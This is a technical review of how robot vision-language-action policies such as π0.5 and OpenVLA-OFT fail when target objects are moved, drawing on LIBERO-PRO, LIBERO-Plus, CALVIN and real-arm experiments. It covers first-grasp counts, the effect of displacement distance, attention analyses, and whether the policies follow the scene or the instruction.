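π0.5 has the highest Layout score in the table, but it scored between 8% and 47% under LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation, depending on the suite and the test. The Layout scores therefore do not show that the newer policies reliably find moved objects.

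The most informative comparison is between JAM (Wan) and Fast-WAM, which share an architecture, a training budget and a set of test scenes. Fast-WAM learns to generate future video as well as actions, while JAM (Wan) instead learns to predict a compressed encoding of the future images. JAM (Wan) succeeded on 81.4% of Layout variants, compared with 67.3% for Fast-WAM, but its success rate on the original tasks was only about a point higher. Yu and colleagues ran 1,506 of the 10,030 variants, once each. If the sample was proportional, it included about 230 layouts, and JAM (Wan) succeeded on a little over 30 more of them than Fast-WAM. They don't report separate scores for moved targets.

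Comparisons between papers are less reliable because their protocols differ. *ΔWAM* lists two Layout scores for π0, 68.9% from the original benchmark and 76.4% from a rerun. Fast-WAM also has two scores, nearly seven points apart. Some of that gap could be chance, since the sample has only 1,506 variants, and the two groups may also have trained Fast-WAM differently.

Ma and colleagues tested a policy trained only on the standard LIBERO demonstrations, running one episode on each of the 10,030 variants. It solved 1,206 of the 1,525 layouts. Their task counts match those of Fei and colleagues for every kind of change, but not for every suite, so comparing Layout scores suite by suite across papers is risky. Hugging Face's *LIBERO-plus*, part of the documentation for its robot-learning library, recommends a far smaller test, with ten episodes per task and 400 in all. Scores from that test wouldn't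 be comparable with any in the table.

*ΔWAM* reports that its policy succeeded 87.8% of the time across all seven kinds of change, ahead of π0.5's 85.7%. But weighting the policy's seven scores by the number of variants in each gives about 83%, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. The error may be in the Layout score, although the paper treats that score as a real weakness and attributes it to large geometric rearrangements. ΔWAM trailed π0.5 on Layout in LIBERO-Plus, but it led by 91.3% to 56.8% on RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a benchmark for two-armed robots that applies the same seven kinds of change.

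## How often does the gripper go to the old location?

The published LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus results don't include counts of where the arm went. Zhang and colleagues provided these counts in a 2026 preprint, based on where the gripper first closed. On one suite of tasks, five of the six policies went back to the training location almost every time. On the other suites, the gripper often closed on the right object, and the policy failed later in the task.

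### How the test sorts first closes

The main test uses five tasks from the Object suite, in which the robot must put alphabet soup, BBQ sauce, butter, chocolate pudding or orange juice in a basket. Zhang and colleagues applied LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation, which swaps the positions of the requested item and another item.

The protocol credits every first close of the gripper to an object, so it wouldn't count a return to an empty spot. The swap puts another object at the training location, so a first close on that object means that the arm went back.

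Two of the five tasks, BBQ sauce and butter, are ambiguous because the swap moves the target from one of the Object suite's two fixed target locations to the other. If the gripper closes on the butter, the policy may have found the butter in the image, or it may have gone to a location it learned from another task. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a looser criterion, which accepts every first close on the target, and a conservative one, which rejects those closes in these two tasks.

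All the policies ran from the same 20 start states. Four policies used two random seeds, for 200 episodes each, and OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA used one seed.

| Policy | Episodes | On the target, both criteria | On the target, looser criterion only | At the training location | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
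| π0-FAST | 200 | 0 | 0 | 199 | 1 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 3 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 28 | 14 | 121 | 37 |

The first five policies closed the gripper at the training location in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the target. Poor grasping can't explain this, because when nothing had moved, π0 and π0.5 each first closed the gripper on the target in all 200 episodes of the same tasks.

π0.5 is the exception, but only partly. It went to the training location in 121 of 200 episodes and closed on the moved target in 42 by the looser criterion. The other 37 closes landed on some third object or on the basket, so about a quarter of its misses were not returns to the old location.

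The conservative count for π0.5 is 28 of 200 episodes, or 14%. This understates how well the policy did, because the 200 include 80 episodes from the two ambiguous tasks, where no gripper close could count. In the other 120 episodes, π0.5 reached the target 23% of the time, close to the 21% that the looser criterion gives overall.

The result for π0.5 is stable. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the 200 episodes, the conservative and looser counts each rose by one. In another 250 episodes from 50 start states, the gripper first closed at the training location 154 times (62%).

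### All ten Object tasks

Zhang and colleagues had chosen the five tasks partly because they also suited a companion test with changed instructions, which could have skewed the counts. They then ran all ten Object tasks from 50 start states each. The five policies that had always gone to the old location in the five-task test did so in 466 to 496 of 500 episodes. The ten-task run used a different OpenVLA-OFT network, fine-tuned on all four suites instead of on Object alone, and its gripper still closed on the target in only one episode.

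π0.5 had a Reach of 22.0%, and all of its 110 reaches came from four tasks. It closed first on the cream cheese in 50 of 50 episodes, on the butter in 25, on the alphabet soup in 21 and on the orange juice in 14. For the salad dressing, BBQ sauce, ketchup, tomato sauce, milk and chocolate pudding, it never did. A Reach of 22% therefore describes a policy that finds certain relocated objects and almost never finds the rest.

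The cream cheese is also a doubtful case, because the swap puts it at the other of the suite's two fixed locations, as happens in five of the ten tasks. Excluding those five tasks lowers π0.5's Reach to 14.0%. This is not the same measurement as the 14% from the smaller test, because here the conservative criterion also drops the ambiguous tasks from the denominator. Changing the random seed made little difference. A second run of all 500 episodes gave a Reach of 22.6% by the looser criterion.

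π0.5 succeeded only when its gripper's first close was on the target. This was true of all 83 successes in the 500 Object episodes, and of its 166 successes on Goal and 226 on Spatial, if first contact is used for tasks without grasping. An arm that closed on the wrong object could in principle let go and fetch the right one, but π0.5 never completed a task that way, and other policies did so only very rarely on Object.

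### Suites where the gripper usually finds the target

The table gives Reach and then success for the six policies. The first three columns cover LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation, with 500 episodes per cell. Zhang and colleagues left out the Long suite. The last column covers the 1,525 Layout scenes of LIBERO-Plus, which they ran once each.

| Policy | Object: Reach / success | Goal: Reach / success | Spatial: Reach / success | LIBERO-Plus Layout: Reach / success |
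|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.2% / 0.6% | 29.6% / 0.0% | 85.4% / 27.6% | 87.7% / 72.6% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% / 0.0% | 24.8% / 0.0% | 88.8% / 0.0% | 88.5% / 60.0% |
| TurboVLA | 0.8% / 0.2% | 31.6% / 1.0% | 71.2% / 16.2% | 88.1% / 73.2% |
| π0-FAST | 0.0% / 0.0% | 48.6% / 4.6% | 90.0% / 29.0% | 91.1% / 74.3% |
| π0 | 0.0% / 0.2% | 22.8% / 14.0% | 90.0% / 8.4% | 90.4% / 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 22.0% / 16.6% | 75.8% / 33.2% | 90.0% / 45.2% | 94.5% / 85.8% |

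In these figures, the near-universal return to the old location is specific to the Object suite. On the Goal suite, the policies' behavior varies widely by task. All six reached the target in 94% to 100% of episodes when asked to open the top drawer and put the bowl inside, but none reached it when asked to put the cream cheese in the bowl or to open the middle drawer. For "turn on the stove", π0.5 touched the stove first in 98% of episodes, and the other five policies never did.

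The high Reach on Spatial probably isn't evidence that the policies can find moved bowls. The three π policies reached the target in every episode of nine tasks and in no episode of the tenth, where the bowl starts on a cookie box. SmolVLA, which never reached a relocated grocery on Object, reached the bowl in every episode of eight Spatial tasks. Policies that return to old locations would produce this pattern if the swap usually left the target bowl where it was in training and moved something else. Chen and colleagues report that LIBERO-PRO exchanges either objects or destinations, which would allow for this. Zhang and colleagues don't say what moved in each Spatial task, so this is a guess, but the benchmark's scene files could confirm it.

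If the guess is right, Reach on Spatial mostly measures whether a policy can pick up a bowl that hasn't moved. The low success rates would then come from failures to place the bowl on the plate, which is no longer in its usual place.

The Layout scores are more informative about moved targets, although by the earlier estimate the target did not move in up to about 36% of the scenes. Even if every policy reached the target in all of those scenes, each must still have gone to the target first in roughly 80% or more of the scenes where it had moved. In the scenes where it had moved, the old location is normally empty and the shifts are probably short. Either could explain why SmolVLA did so well on Layout after failing every time on Object.

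For all six policies, more than half of the layout failures also came after the gripper had closed on the target on its first try. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 27.4% of episodes, but its first close missed the target in only 12.3%. These counts suggest that returns to the old location can account for less than half of the drop in success on LIBERO-Plus, from which Fei and colleagues had inferred a "positional bias".

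### What goes wrong after a correct reach

When π0.5 reached the target under the Position perturbation, it completed the task in 75% of episodes on Object, 50% on Spatial and 44% on Goal. Some other policies did far worse. For example, π0 reached the target in 450 Spatial episodes but completed the task in only 42 of them.

Some of these failures may not be caused by the policies. Zhang and colleagues also tested several corrected or retrained policies, but in six tasks, four on Goal and two on Spatial, none of the policies they tried ever succeeded. In five of those six, π0.5 reached the target in 60% to 100% of episodes. These five tasks account for 230 of the 437 Goal and Spatial episodes in which π0.5 reached the target and then failed.

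The researchers do not identify a cause. The tasks may be impossible to complete in the rearranged scenes, or the policies may share a weakness. Testing a scripted robot that knows where everything is could distinguish between these explanations. Chen and colleagues ran such a check on Object tasks with changed instructions, but not on the rearranged scenes.

To find where the policy failed, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Guide, Act*, divided each pick-and-place task into reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. A conventional controller, given the true positions, performed some of these stages, and the policy did the rest with its weights unchanged.

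The table shows π0.5's success rate under the Position perturbation. The percentages are consistent with about 130 episodes per row, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Stages the controller performed | Task success |
|---|---|
| reaching | 42.3% |
| reaching and carrying | 68.5% |
| reaching, carrying and placing | 71.5% |

On its own, π0.5 lifted the right object in 42.3% of these episodes. (The match with the first row is a coincidence.) That rose to 93.1% when the controller brought the open gripper to a point above the target. Most of the failures therefore happened because the gripper didn't reach the object, and π0.5 could still grasp it at the new location. Zheng and colleagues report similar improvements for the other architectures they tested.

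With help only in reaching, π0.5 lifted the target in 93.1% of episodes but completed the task in only 42.3%, so in about half of all episodes it lifted the right object and still failed. Adding help with carrying turned about half of those failures into successes. This would fit with the arm taking the object to the destination's old location, but the experiment doesn't show where the arm was heading. The controller might also have helped by avoiding a collision or saving time.

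Even with help on every stage except the grasp, 28.5% of episodes remained unfinished, far more than the 7% in which π0.5 failed to lift the object. Knowing where objects are evidently didn't prevent every failure. Some of the remaining failures could come from tasks like the six that no method completed, if the two groups' test sets overlap on those tasks.

### Reruns by other groups

Other groups have rerun LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation with the released π0.5, and their success rates are fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues agree to within two points on Object, Goal and Spatial. The two earlier Spatial results were far apart, but with these two groups reporting 45.2% and 46.6%, Zhou and colleagues' 20% now looks like the outlier.

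Zheng and colleagues ran π0.5 for 8,000 episodes across four of LIBERO-PRO's perturbations. In the 2,000 episodes that tested relocated objects, π0.5 succeeded 22.2% of the time. It succeeded 25.1% of the time when the instruction asked for a different target, 80.2% when the researchers changed an object's appearance, and 92.0% when they paraphrased the instruction.

Their score for relocated objects is a few points lower than the others'. The four suite scores from Chen and colleagues average 27.1%. The gap is widest on the Long suite, where Zheng and colleagues measured 2.4% and Chen and colleagues measured 9.4%. In a 500-episode suite, those scores equal 12 and 47 successes, and a single task could produce that difference.

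These are all success rates, which don't show where the arm went. Apart from the first-close counts, the best evidence of that is Chen and colleagues' hand labels of individual episodes. π0.5 departed from its original behaviour in only five of their 30 Object swaps. In two of those episodes it performed a different task from its training, and in the other three it did the task correctly or nearly so.

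They labelled GR00T-N1.7's episodes the same way. In 69 Object episodes with swapped or slightly shifted items, it followed a familiar movement in 58, compared with 40 for π0.5. The two policies share no component in the part of the network that produces actions, so the failure isn't specific to the π family's design. But some of these episodes moved the target by only 10 cm, where a familiar movement may still succeed, so not all 58 are errors.

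Labelling by eye involves judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the 381 episodes in the wider study, which also covered changed instructions. The two annotators agreed 91% of the time on whether the policy had fallen back on familiar behaviour.

### When the requested object is absent

Zhou and colleagues describe an episode with a missing bottle but don't report how often such episodes occurred. The first-close protocol can't measure this either, because it always assigns an object to the gripper's first close.

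*Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (Vo, Hanyu et al., 2025) reports numbers from a related test on a real UR10e arm. In each trial, a single object sat on a table and the robot was told to put a named object in a bin. The object on the table and the named object were each ketchup, mustard, a coffee bag or a bottle of olive oil. The test covered all 16 combinations, with 20 trials each. In 12 combinations the requested object was missing, and the right response was to leave the table alone.

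π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly picked up whatever was there. In almost all of the mismatched combinations their pick-up rates stayed high, often above 75%. Vo and colleagues conclude that the policies give little weight to the instruction and grasp whenever a plausible object is in view. They blame fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, which contains no examples of a request that the robot should refuse.

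Grasping the ketchup when asked for the mustard is a different failure from closing on an empty spot. A policy could do this because it saw the ketchup and ignored the word "mustard", or because it went to the mustard's remembered location and the ketchup was there. The test shows that these policies rarely stop when the target is missing, but not how often they go to the target's old location.

### Other simulators and real arms

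There is little evidence from outside LIBERO. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5 on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which an arm operates a drawer, a slider, a switch and a button and handles blocks. Training uses three scenes, A, B and C, with the fixtures in different places, and testing uses a fourth, D. The robot receives five instructions, each only after it has completed the previous one.

After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5 completed the first task in 89.2% of 1,000 CALVIN sequences, three in a row in 72.2% and all five in 57.6%, which is about 90% per task throughout. This is far better than its results under LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation, perhaps partly because CALVIN's demonstrations already pair the same instruction with different locations. But the result comes from a single training run, and there is no score for the same policy in a scene it had trained on. CALVIN also counts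 completed tasks, so its scores don't show where the gripper went when a task failed.

Researchers have tested real robot arms on unseen object positions for some time. The 2024 OpenVLA paper included such positions in its real-robot tests of generalisation, but it too scored how well the robot did the task, not where the gripper went when it failed.

The closest real-world equivalent of LIBERO-PRO is the experiment Chen and colleagues ran on a UR5e arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera. They put a Coke can, a coffee can, a milk candy and a purple cube on a table with a cardboard box. The instruction was always to pick up one of the four objects and put it in the box. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 400 demonstrations, 100 for each object, all recorded with the same table layout.

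| Test condition | Successes |
|---|---|
| Training arrangement | 40 of 40 |
| Reworded instruction | 19 of 20 |
| White coffee can or white box at the trained positions | 9 of 10 |
| Objects and box at new positions | 3 of 40 |
| White coffee can, everything at new positions | 0 of 10 |
| Coke can and coffee can swapped | 4 of 20 |

As in the simulations, the policy coped with new wording and a new colour but almost always failed when the positions changed. The arm could reach the new positions, since versions of π0.5 trained on more varied arrangements succeeded in most of the same trials. The amount of data didn't seem to matter much. A version trained on a quarter of the demonstrations from the same single arrangement succeeded in 1 of the 50 trials at new positions, compared with 3 for the version trained on all of them.

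In those 50 trials the box moved as well as the objects, so an arm that found the object could still have failed by carrying it to the box's old place. The swap test avoids this problem because only the two cans changed places. But it is also the smallest test of the failure as LIBERO-PRO defines it, with only 20 trials. The policy succeeded in 4 of them, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 42%.

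All of these trials used one arm and one family of policies in one laboratory, and Chen and colleagues report only whether the object ended up in the box. A failure in the swap test could mean that the gripper closed on the wrong can at the old location or that it went to the right can and gripped it badly, since partial grasps also counted as failures.

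## How does the failure change with the distance the object is moved?

LIBERO's start positions vary by a few centimetres, and policies can handle that. LIBERO-PRO's swaps move objects much further, and most policies fail. Two groups moved objects by a range of distances to find out what happens in between. Zhou and colleagues reported a sharp cut-off for each policy. Zhang and colleagues' results are less clear-cut and depend heavily on which object moves and where it ends up.

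### LIBERO-PRO's curve

Zhou and colleagues plotted success against displacement for three policies. OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once the object had moved more than 0.2 units. π0.5 still succeeded in some episodes up to about 0.4 units, then dropped to zero. Zhou and colleagues credit π0.5's stronger architecture and broader training data, but the curve can't show whether either caused the difference.

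The curve is hard to interpret because Zhou and colleagues don't define the unit or say how many tasks and episodes each point covers. They describe the variation in LIBERO's start positions as too small to see but give no figure for it. If the curve uses the same units as LIBERO's scene files, OpenVLA and π0 stopped succeeding when the object was moved four times the width of the 0.05-unit square where the drawer task's bowl can start.

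The unit is probably metres, which would put the cut-offs at 20 and 40 cm. A much smaller unit wouldn't fit Zhang and colleagues' later finding that π0 usually reached a wine bottle they had moved 15 cm.

### How far the swaps moved objects

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far each requested object moved in LIBERO-PRO's swaps on the Object suite. The alphabet soup moved 17.9 cm, the ketchup 38.2 cm and the other eight objects between 22.0 and 25.6 cm. If π0's limit is 20 cm, nine of the ten swaps exceed it, so its near-zero score on them is little evidence of how it handles smaller shifts.

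Distance doesn't explain why π0.5 handles some swaps and not others. Five of the objects moved the same 22.0 cm, from one of the suite's two fixed target locations to the other. π0.5 reached the cream cheese, reached the butter half the time, and didn't reach the BBQ sauce, the tomato sauce or the milk. The familiar location may have helped with the first two, but it didn't help with the other three.

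### Moving one object and leaving its old place empty

A swap moves the target and also puts another object in its place. Zhang and colleagues avoided the second change in a test on the Goal suite by moving the bowl, the cream cheese and the wine bottle to the same six positions on the table and leaving the training location empty. The objects start from different places, so the displacements ranged from 12.9 to 47.5 cm. Each of the six policies attempted each of the 18 scenes ten times. With the objects at their training locations, all six closed the gripper on the target first in every episode.

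The table groups the results by how far the object was moved. Each policy ran 40 episodes under 20 cm, 40 at 20 to 30 cm and 100 beyond 30 cm.

| Policy | Reach, under 20 cm | Reach, 20 to 30 cm | Reach, over 30 cm | Success, under 20 cm | Success, 20 to 30 cm | Success, over 30 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 100% | 55% | 24% | 47.5% | 57.5% | 6% |
| π0-FAST | 80% | 50% | 3% | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
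| π0 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 2.5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA almost never reached the target, even at the shortest distances. Their failures under LIBERO-PRO therefore can't be caused only by another object at the old location.

π0's results agree with the curve from Zhou and colleagues, since it reached nothing beyond 20 cm. π0.5 fits less well. It completed no task in any of the nine scenes beyond 31.1 cm, although the curve shows some success up to roughly 40 cm, if the unit is the metre. The two groups may simply have used different tasks.

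These percentages are uncertain because the ten episodes in each scene mostly repeat the same test, differing only in LIBERO's small variations. π0.5 reached 24 of the 100 targets beyond 30 cm, and all 24 reaches came from four of the ten scenes. Treating the ten scene averages as the data gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 47%, compared with about 17% to 33% if the 100 episodes were independent. The middle group is even less certain because it has only four scenes, in which π0.5's Reach was 0%, 20%, 100% and 100%.

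### Why π0.5's success rises and then falls

π0.5's Reach fell from each distance group to the next, but its success went from 47.5% to 57.5% and then to 6.0%. The scene-by-scene results explain this. Each cell in the table gives the displacement, then π0.5's Reach and success, with each object's scenes ordered from nearest to farthest.

| Bowl | Cream cheese | Wine bottle |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5 cm: 20% / 50% | 12.9 cm: 100% / 90% | 15.1 cm: 100% / 100% |
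| 23.7 cm: 100% / 90% | 14.5 cm: 100% / 0% | 35.0 cm: 40% / 0% |
| 26.5 cm: 100% / 90% | 18.8 cm: 100% / 0% | 35.3 cm: 70% / 0% |
| 31.1 cm: 60% / 60% | 26.9 cm: 0% / 0% | 41.5 cm: 0% / 0% |
| 42.8 cm: 0% / 0% | 33.9 cm: 0% / 0% | 41.5 cm: 70% / 0% |
| 47.5 cm: 0% / 0% | 42.0 cm: 0% / 0% | 45.3 cm: 0% / 0% |

The nearest group has three cream cheese scenes and one wine bottle scene, and the middle group has three bowl scenes and one cream cheese scene, so comparing the groups mostly means comparing objects. For any single object, π0.5's success stays the same or falls as distance increases, except between the two nearest bowl scenes, where it rises.

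Two cream cheese scenes lower the nearest group's success rate. π0.5's gripper closed on the cheese first in all 20 episodes, but the policy never completed the task. A corrected version of π0.5 succeeded in 14 of the same 20 episodes, so the task was possible. Zhang and colleagues don't say what went wrong after the gripper closed.

In the nearest bowl scene, π0.5 succeeded in five episodes, but its first grasp attempt was on the bowl in only two. In at least three episodes, it must have closed the gripper somewhere else and then recovered, which it never did after LIBERO-PRO's swaps. This may be because the training location was empty. After a swap, the gripper picks up the wrong object, but if it closes on nothing, the arm can try again.

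Beyond 30 cm, π0.5 reached the wine bottle in 18 of 50 episodes but never completed the task. Those 18 were three-quarters of its 24 reaches at that range, so the 24% reach rate overstates how often it could do anything useful there.

### The same test with ten groceries

Zhang and colleagues ran a larger version of the test on the Object suite, placing each of ten groceries at six new positions. π0.5 reached the target in 179 of 200 episodes when the target had moved less than 20 cm, in 16 of 143 at 20 to 30 cm and in none of 246 beyond 30 cm. It completed the task 105, 8 and 0 times in the same three ranges.

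Reach fell much faster on Object than on Goal. At 20 to 30 cm it was 11% on Object and 55% on Goal, and beyond 30 cm it was zero on Object and 24% on Goal. The difference may come from the demonstrations, in which the arm always picks up the target at one of two places on Object but moves to the stove, cabinet, rack and plate on Goal. Training on movements across more of the table might make it easier for the arm to reach an object in an unusual spot, but nobody has tested this.

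π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 29 of 30 episodes in the larger test, which moved it to three new positions less than 20 cm from its original one, but in only 21 of 50 when LIBERO-PRO's swap moved it 17.9 cm. The object that took the soup's place probably contributed to the difference, though the soup also moved in a different direction.

### Why distance might matter

Zhang and colleagues propose that π0.5 uses what it sees mainly to make local corrections. The policy adjusts its aim if the object is close to where the arm is going, but if the object is far away, the images don't influence the movement enough to redirect the arm.

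They base this on measurements of attention inside π0.5. The network splits its inputs into units called tokens. Each camera image becomes 256 tokens, one per patch of the picture, and the instruction becomes another set. Each of the ten predicted actions also has its own token. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the patches showing the requested object received and divided it by the average for that camera. A value of 1 means that the object received no more attention than the rest of the picture.

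These measurements cover six moments during the first 30 steps of 1,378 episodes, using the ten groceries at their training locations and the six new positions. The 8,268 observations were sorted by the distance between the gripper and the object. Attention from the words that name the object stayed high through the overview camera, even when the object was far from the gripper. Attention from the action tokens fell as the distance grew, particularly through the wrist camera.

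This suggests that the instruction steers the arm towards the training location. If the object is close by, it would come into the wrist camera's view and the action tokens would use it, so the next plan would correct the aim. If the object is 30 cm away, it is probably outside that view and the action tokens would use it only weakly, so the arm would carry on to the old location. π0.5 replans often, but the distant object would have little influence on each new plan.

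A policy may not need to know which object it is looking at to make small corrections. π0.5 followed most of the 10 cm shifts that Chen and colleagues tried, but after a swap it aimed at whatever stood near the old location. The attention of π0 and π0-FAST doesn't reliably follow a moved object when the instruction names it, yet both policies reached some targets under 20 cm away, though almost none beyond 30 cm.

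The account might also explain why direction matters. Zhang and colleagues moved the wine bottle to two different positions, each 41.5 cm from the original, and π0.5 reached it in none of ten episodes at one and seven of ten at the other. The arm could come within range of an object near its route to the old location, but not of one on the far side of the table. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

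The attention measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the arm's movement could be affecting attention rather than the other way around. High attention is expected when the arm is already heading for the object, since the gripper is close to it and the policy is about to grasp it. Low attention at long range could result from the arm going elsewhere.

The amount of attention is also an imperfect guide to what controls the arm. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues stopped π0.5's action tokens from reading the instruction directly. The policy then reached moved objects more often, although the action tokens' attention to those objects barely changed. A more direct test would start the arm from different places while leaving the object where it is. This would vary the object's distance from the gripper without changing its distance from the training location.

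### Benchmarks with graded difficulty

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested larger shifts in *LIBERO-X*, using policies trained on more varied data. They recorded 2,520 new demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes, fine-tuned five policies on them and tested the policies at five levels of difficulty. Level 1 moves objects slightly and level 2 moves them further. Level 3 also rearranges the scene, such as by swapping the target with another object and adding irrelevant ones. The last two levels change the objects' appearance and the wording of the instruction.

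The table gives success rates for the first three levels. X-VLA and GR00T-N1.5 are VLA policies, and GR00T-N1.5 is an earlier version of GR00T-N1.7, which Chen and colleagues tested.

| Policy | Level 1: small shifts | Level 2: larger shifts | Level 3: rearranged scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0% | 17.6% | 8.8% |
| π0 | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.0% |
| X-VLA | 30.1% | 22.6% | 10.3% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 43.3% | 32.9% | 18.7% |
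| π0.5 | 65.2% | 53.2% | 36.0% |

Success fell by an average of 9.8 points from level 1 to level 2 and by another 12.7 points at level 3. No policy's success collapsed as the shifts grew. At level 2, π0.5 kept about four-fifths of its level 1 success and OpenVLA-OFT kept about three-fifths.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the policies overfit to the spatial arrangements in their training data. Their results are consistent with that, but they define the levels by how they generate the scenes, not by distance, so the level 2 shifts may still be modest. They also report success but not where the arm went. The comparatively mild decline may also reflect the training data, because each scene in their demonstrations supports about six tasks and the recorded movements cover more of the workspace than LIBERO's.

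Two other recent results don't show how failure changes with distance. The LIBERO-Gen benchmark, introduced in *Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* (2026), grades its tests by kind rather than distance, from conditions like those in training to new combinations and new domains. The best policy there, π0.5, scored 64.0% on the spatial tests of new combinations. In *FRAM*, Ito, Hiruma and colleagues (2026) report an average success rate of 67.3% on LIBERO-Plus for a compact policy that predicts the gripper's path in the image and reads visual detail along it. That average combines displacement with camera, lighting and other changes.

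### A cut-off or a gradual decline?

The failure has no fixed cut-off distance, because objects moved the same distance can give different results. π0.5's Reach ranged from 0% to 100% for the five groceries that moved 22.0 cm, and from 0% to 70% for the wine bottle at 41.5 cm. The curve from Zhou and colleagues could be accurate for the tasks they ran, but 20 and 40 cm are not general limits.

When the final position is the same, Reach tends to fall as the object is moved farther, but how soon it falls depends on the object and the position. In the Goal test, the three objects shared six positions. At one of them, π0.5's Reach was 100% for the bottle (moved 15.1 cm), 20% for the bowl (22.5 cm) and 0% for the cheese (26.9 cm). At another, it was still 100% for the bowl (26.5 cm) and 70% for the bottle (35.3 cm).

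For a single object, the rate at which the policy reaches it can drop abruptly with distance. π0.5 reached the cream cheese in all ten episodes when it was moved 18.8 cm and in none when it was moved 26.9 cm. If the policy failed suddenly for each object but at different distances, the average across objects would still decline smoothly, so the drop from 100% to 55% to 24% may not describe any of the three objects.

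The larger Object test doesn't show how sudden the drop is, because Zhang and colleagues tested no distances between about 17 and 25 cm, where most of the drop happens. π0.5 reached 89.5% of the targets that had moved about 11 to 17 cm and 11% of those that had moved 25 to 27 cm. Seven of LIBERO-PRO's ten Object swaps move the target by a distance in that gap, but they also put another object at the old location.

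For OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA, the decline must begin at a much shorter distance. They handle the few centimetres of variation in LIBERO's own start positions, but they almost never reached the target at 12.9 cm, the shortest displacement in the Goal test. Neither test covers the distances in between. These policies reached the target first in about 88% of LIBERO-Plus's layouts, which would make sense if many of those layouts move the object less than 12.9 cm.

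## Does the arm follow the scene, the instruction or the object?

The gripper's first close shows where the arm went but not why. Either the camera images or the instruction could lead the arm back to a location from training. If the images lead it there, the policy may not be using the instruction at all. If the instruction does, the policy is using the words, but as the name of a place.

### Two shortcuts that lead to the same place

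Suppose the instruction is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". Outside the Goal suite, the layout of the table usually identifies the task, so a policy could learn which reach goes with each layout and ignore the instruction (the scene shortcut). Or it could associate the words "alphabet soup" with the soup's training location and reach there regardless of what is on the table (the instruction shortcut). A policy with working visual grounding would find the soup in the current image.

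Chen and colleagues write the grounded policy as π(a | g(s, r(ℓ))), where a is the action, s is the observed scene, ℓ is the instruction, r(ℓ) is the object the instruction refers to, and g finds that object in the scene. They write an idealised instruction shortcut as π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) is the training task whose instruction is closest to ℓ. This second formula doesn't include the scene, so moving the soup can't change the action. In a pure scene shortcut, the scene would determine the task and the instruction would have no effect.

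LIBERO-PRO's Position perturbation can't show which of the two shortcuts a policy is using. It swaps the positions of two objects and leaves the rest of the table alone, so the scene still resembles the one in the demonstrations, and a policy using the scene shortcut reaches for the original task's location. The instruction is also unchanged, so a policy using the instruction shortcut reaches for the target's training location, which is the same spot. Separating the two shortcuts takes a test that keeps the scene but changes the requested object.

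| Test | Scene shortcut leads to | Instruction shortcut leads to | Visual grounding leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects swapped, same instruction | the target's training location | the target's training location | the moved target |
| Same scene, another object requested | the original task's location | the newly requested object's training location | the requested object, where it now stands |

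### Instructions that work interchangeably

An early sign that policies treat object names as places came from Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*. The Object suite has ten tasks, five with the target at the centre of the scene and five with it in the top-right corner. Li used the instruction "pick up the cream cheese" for all the centre tasks and "pick up the alphabet soup" for all the corner tasks. The simulator still judged success by each scene's original target.

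π0 scored 94%, π0-FAST 86%, OpenVLA-OFT 99% and UniVLA 90%. A policy that located the cream cheese or the soup would have failed eight of the ten tasks, because both objects were still in the scene. When Li moved the targets to places other than the centre and the corner, all four policies scored zero. The arm went to the old location, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket.

These results show that the policies weren't going to the named object, but they don't show which shortcut the policies used. The cream cheese instruction was given only in scenes whose own target was at the centre, so both shortcuts led there. OpenVLA-OFT might have scored 99% by ignoring the words, and π0 might have scored 94% by associating them with the centre. Giving the soup instruction in a scene with a central target would have distinguished the two shortcuts.

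Another of Li's experiments is more informative about π0 because it used the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, so the scene can't select the task. Li recorded π0's internal state at the positions of the instruction's words and averaged it over 20 demonstrations of a task. Adding this average back while π0 ran with a blank instruction restored most of its success, raising the rate from 28% to 94% on Object and from 16% to 82% on Goal. The recorded state therefore carried most of the task information the policy needed.

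Li then put orange juice at the wine bottle's training location and moved the bottle to another spot within reach. Given the recorded state and word embeddings from a task that begins with picking up the wine bottle, π0 went to the bottle's old location and grasped the juice. Across four such tasks, it moved the object at the old location to the requested place 85% of the time. Li calls this "spatial overfitting". It looks like the instruction shortcut, but Li was intervening inside the network, so the episodes aren't examples of its normal behaviour.

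LIBERO-Plus found evidence for the scene shortcut by blanking and changing instructions. Zhang and colleagues summarise this and similar work as showing that policies often keep much of their success on the original scenes without instructions, and can carry on with the scene's familiar task when the instruction changes. But π0's success on Object fell from 98% to 28% when Li blanked the instruction, so this isn't true of every policy.

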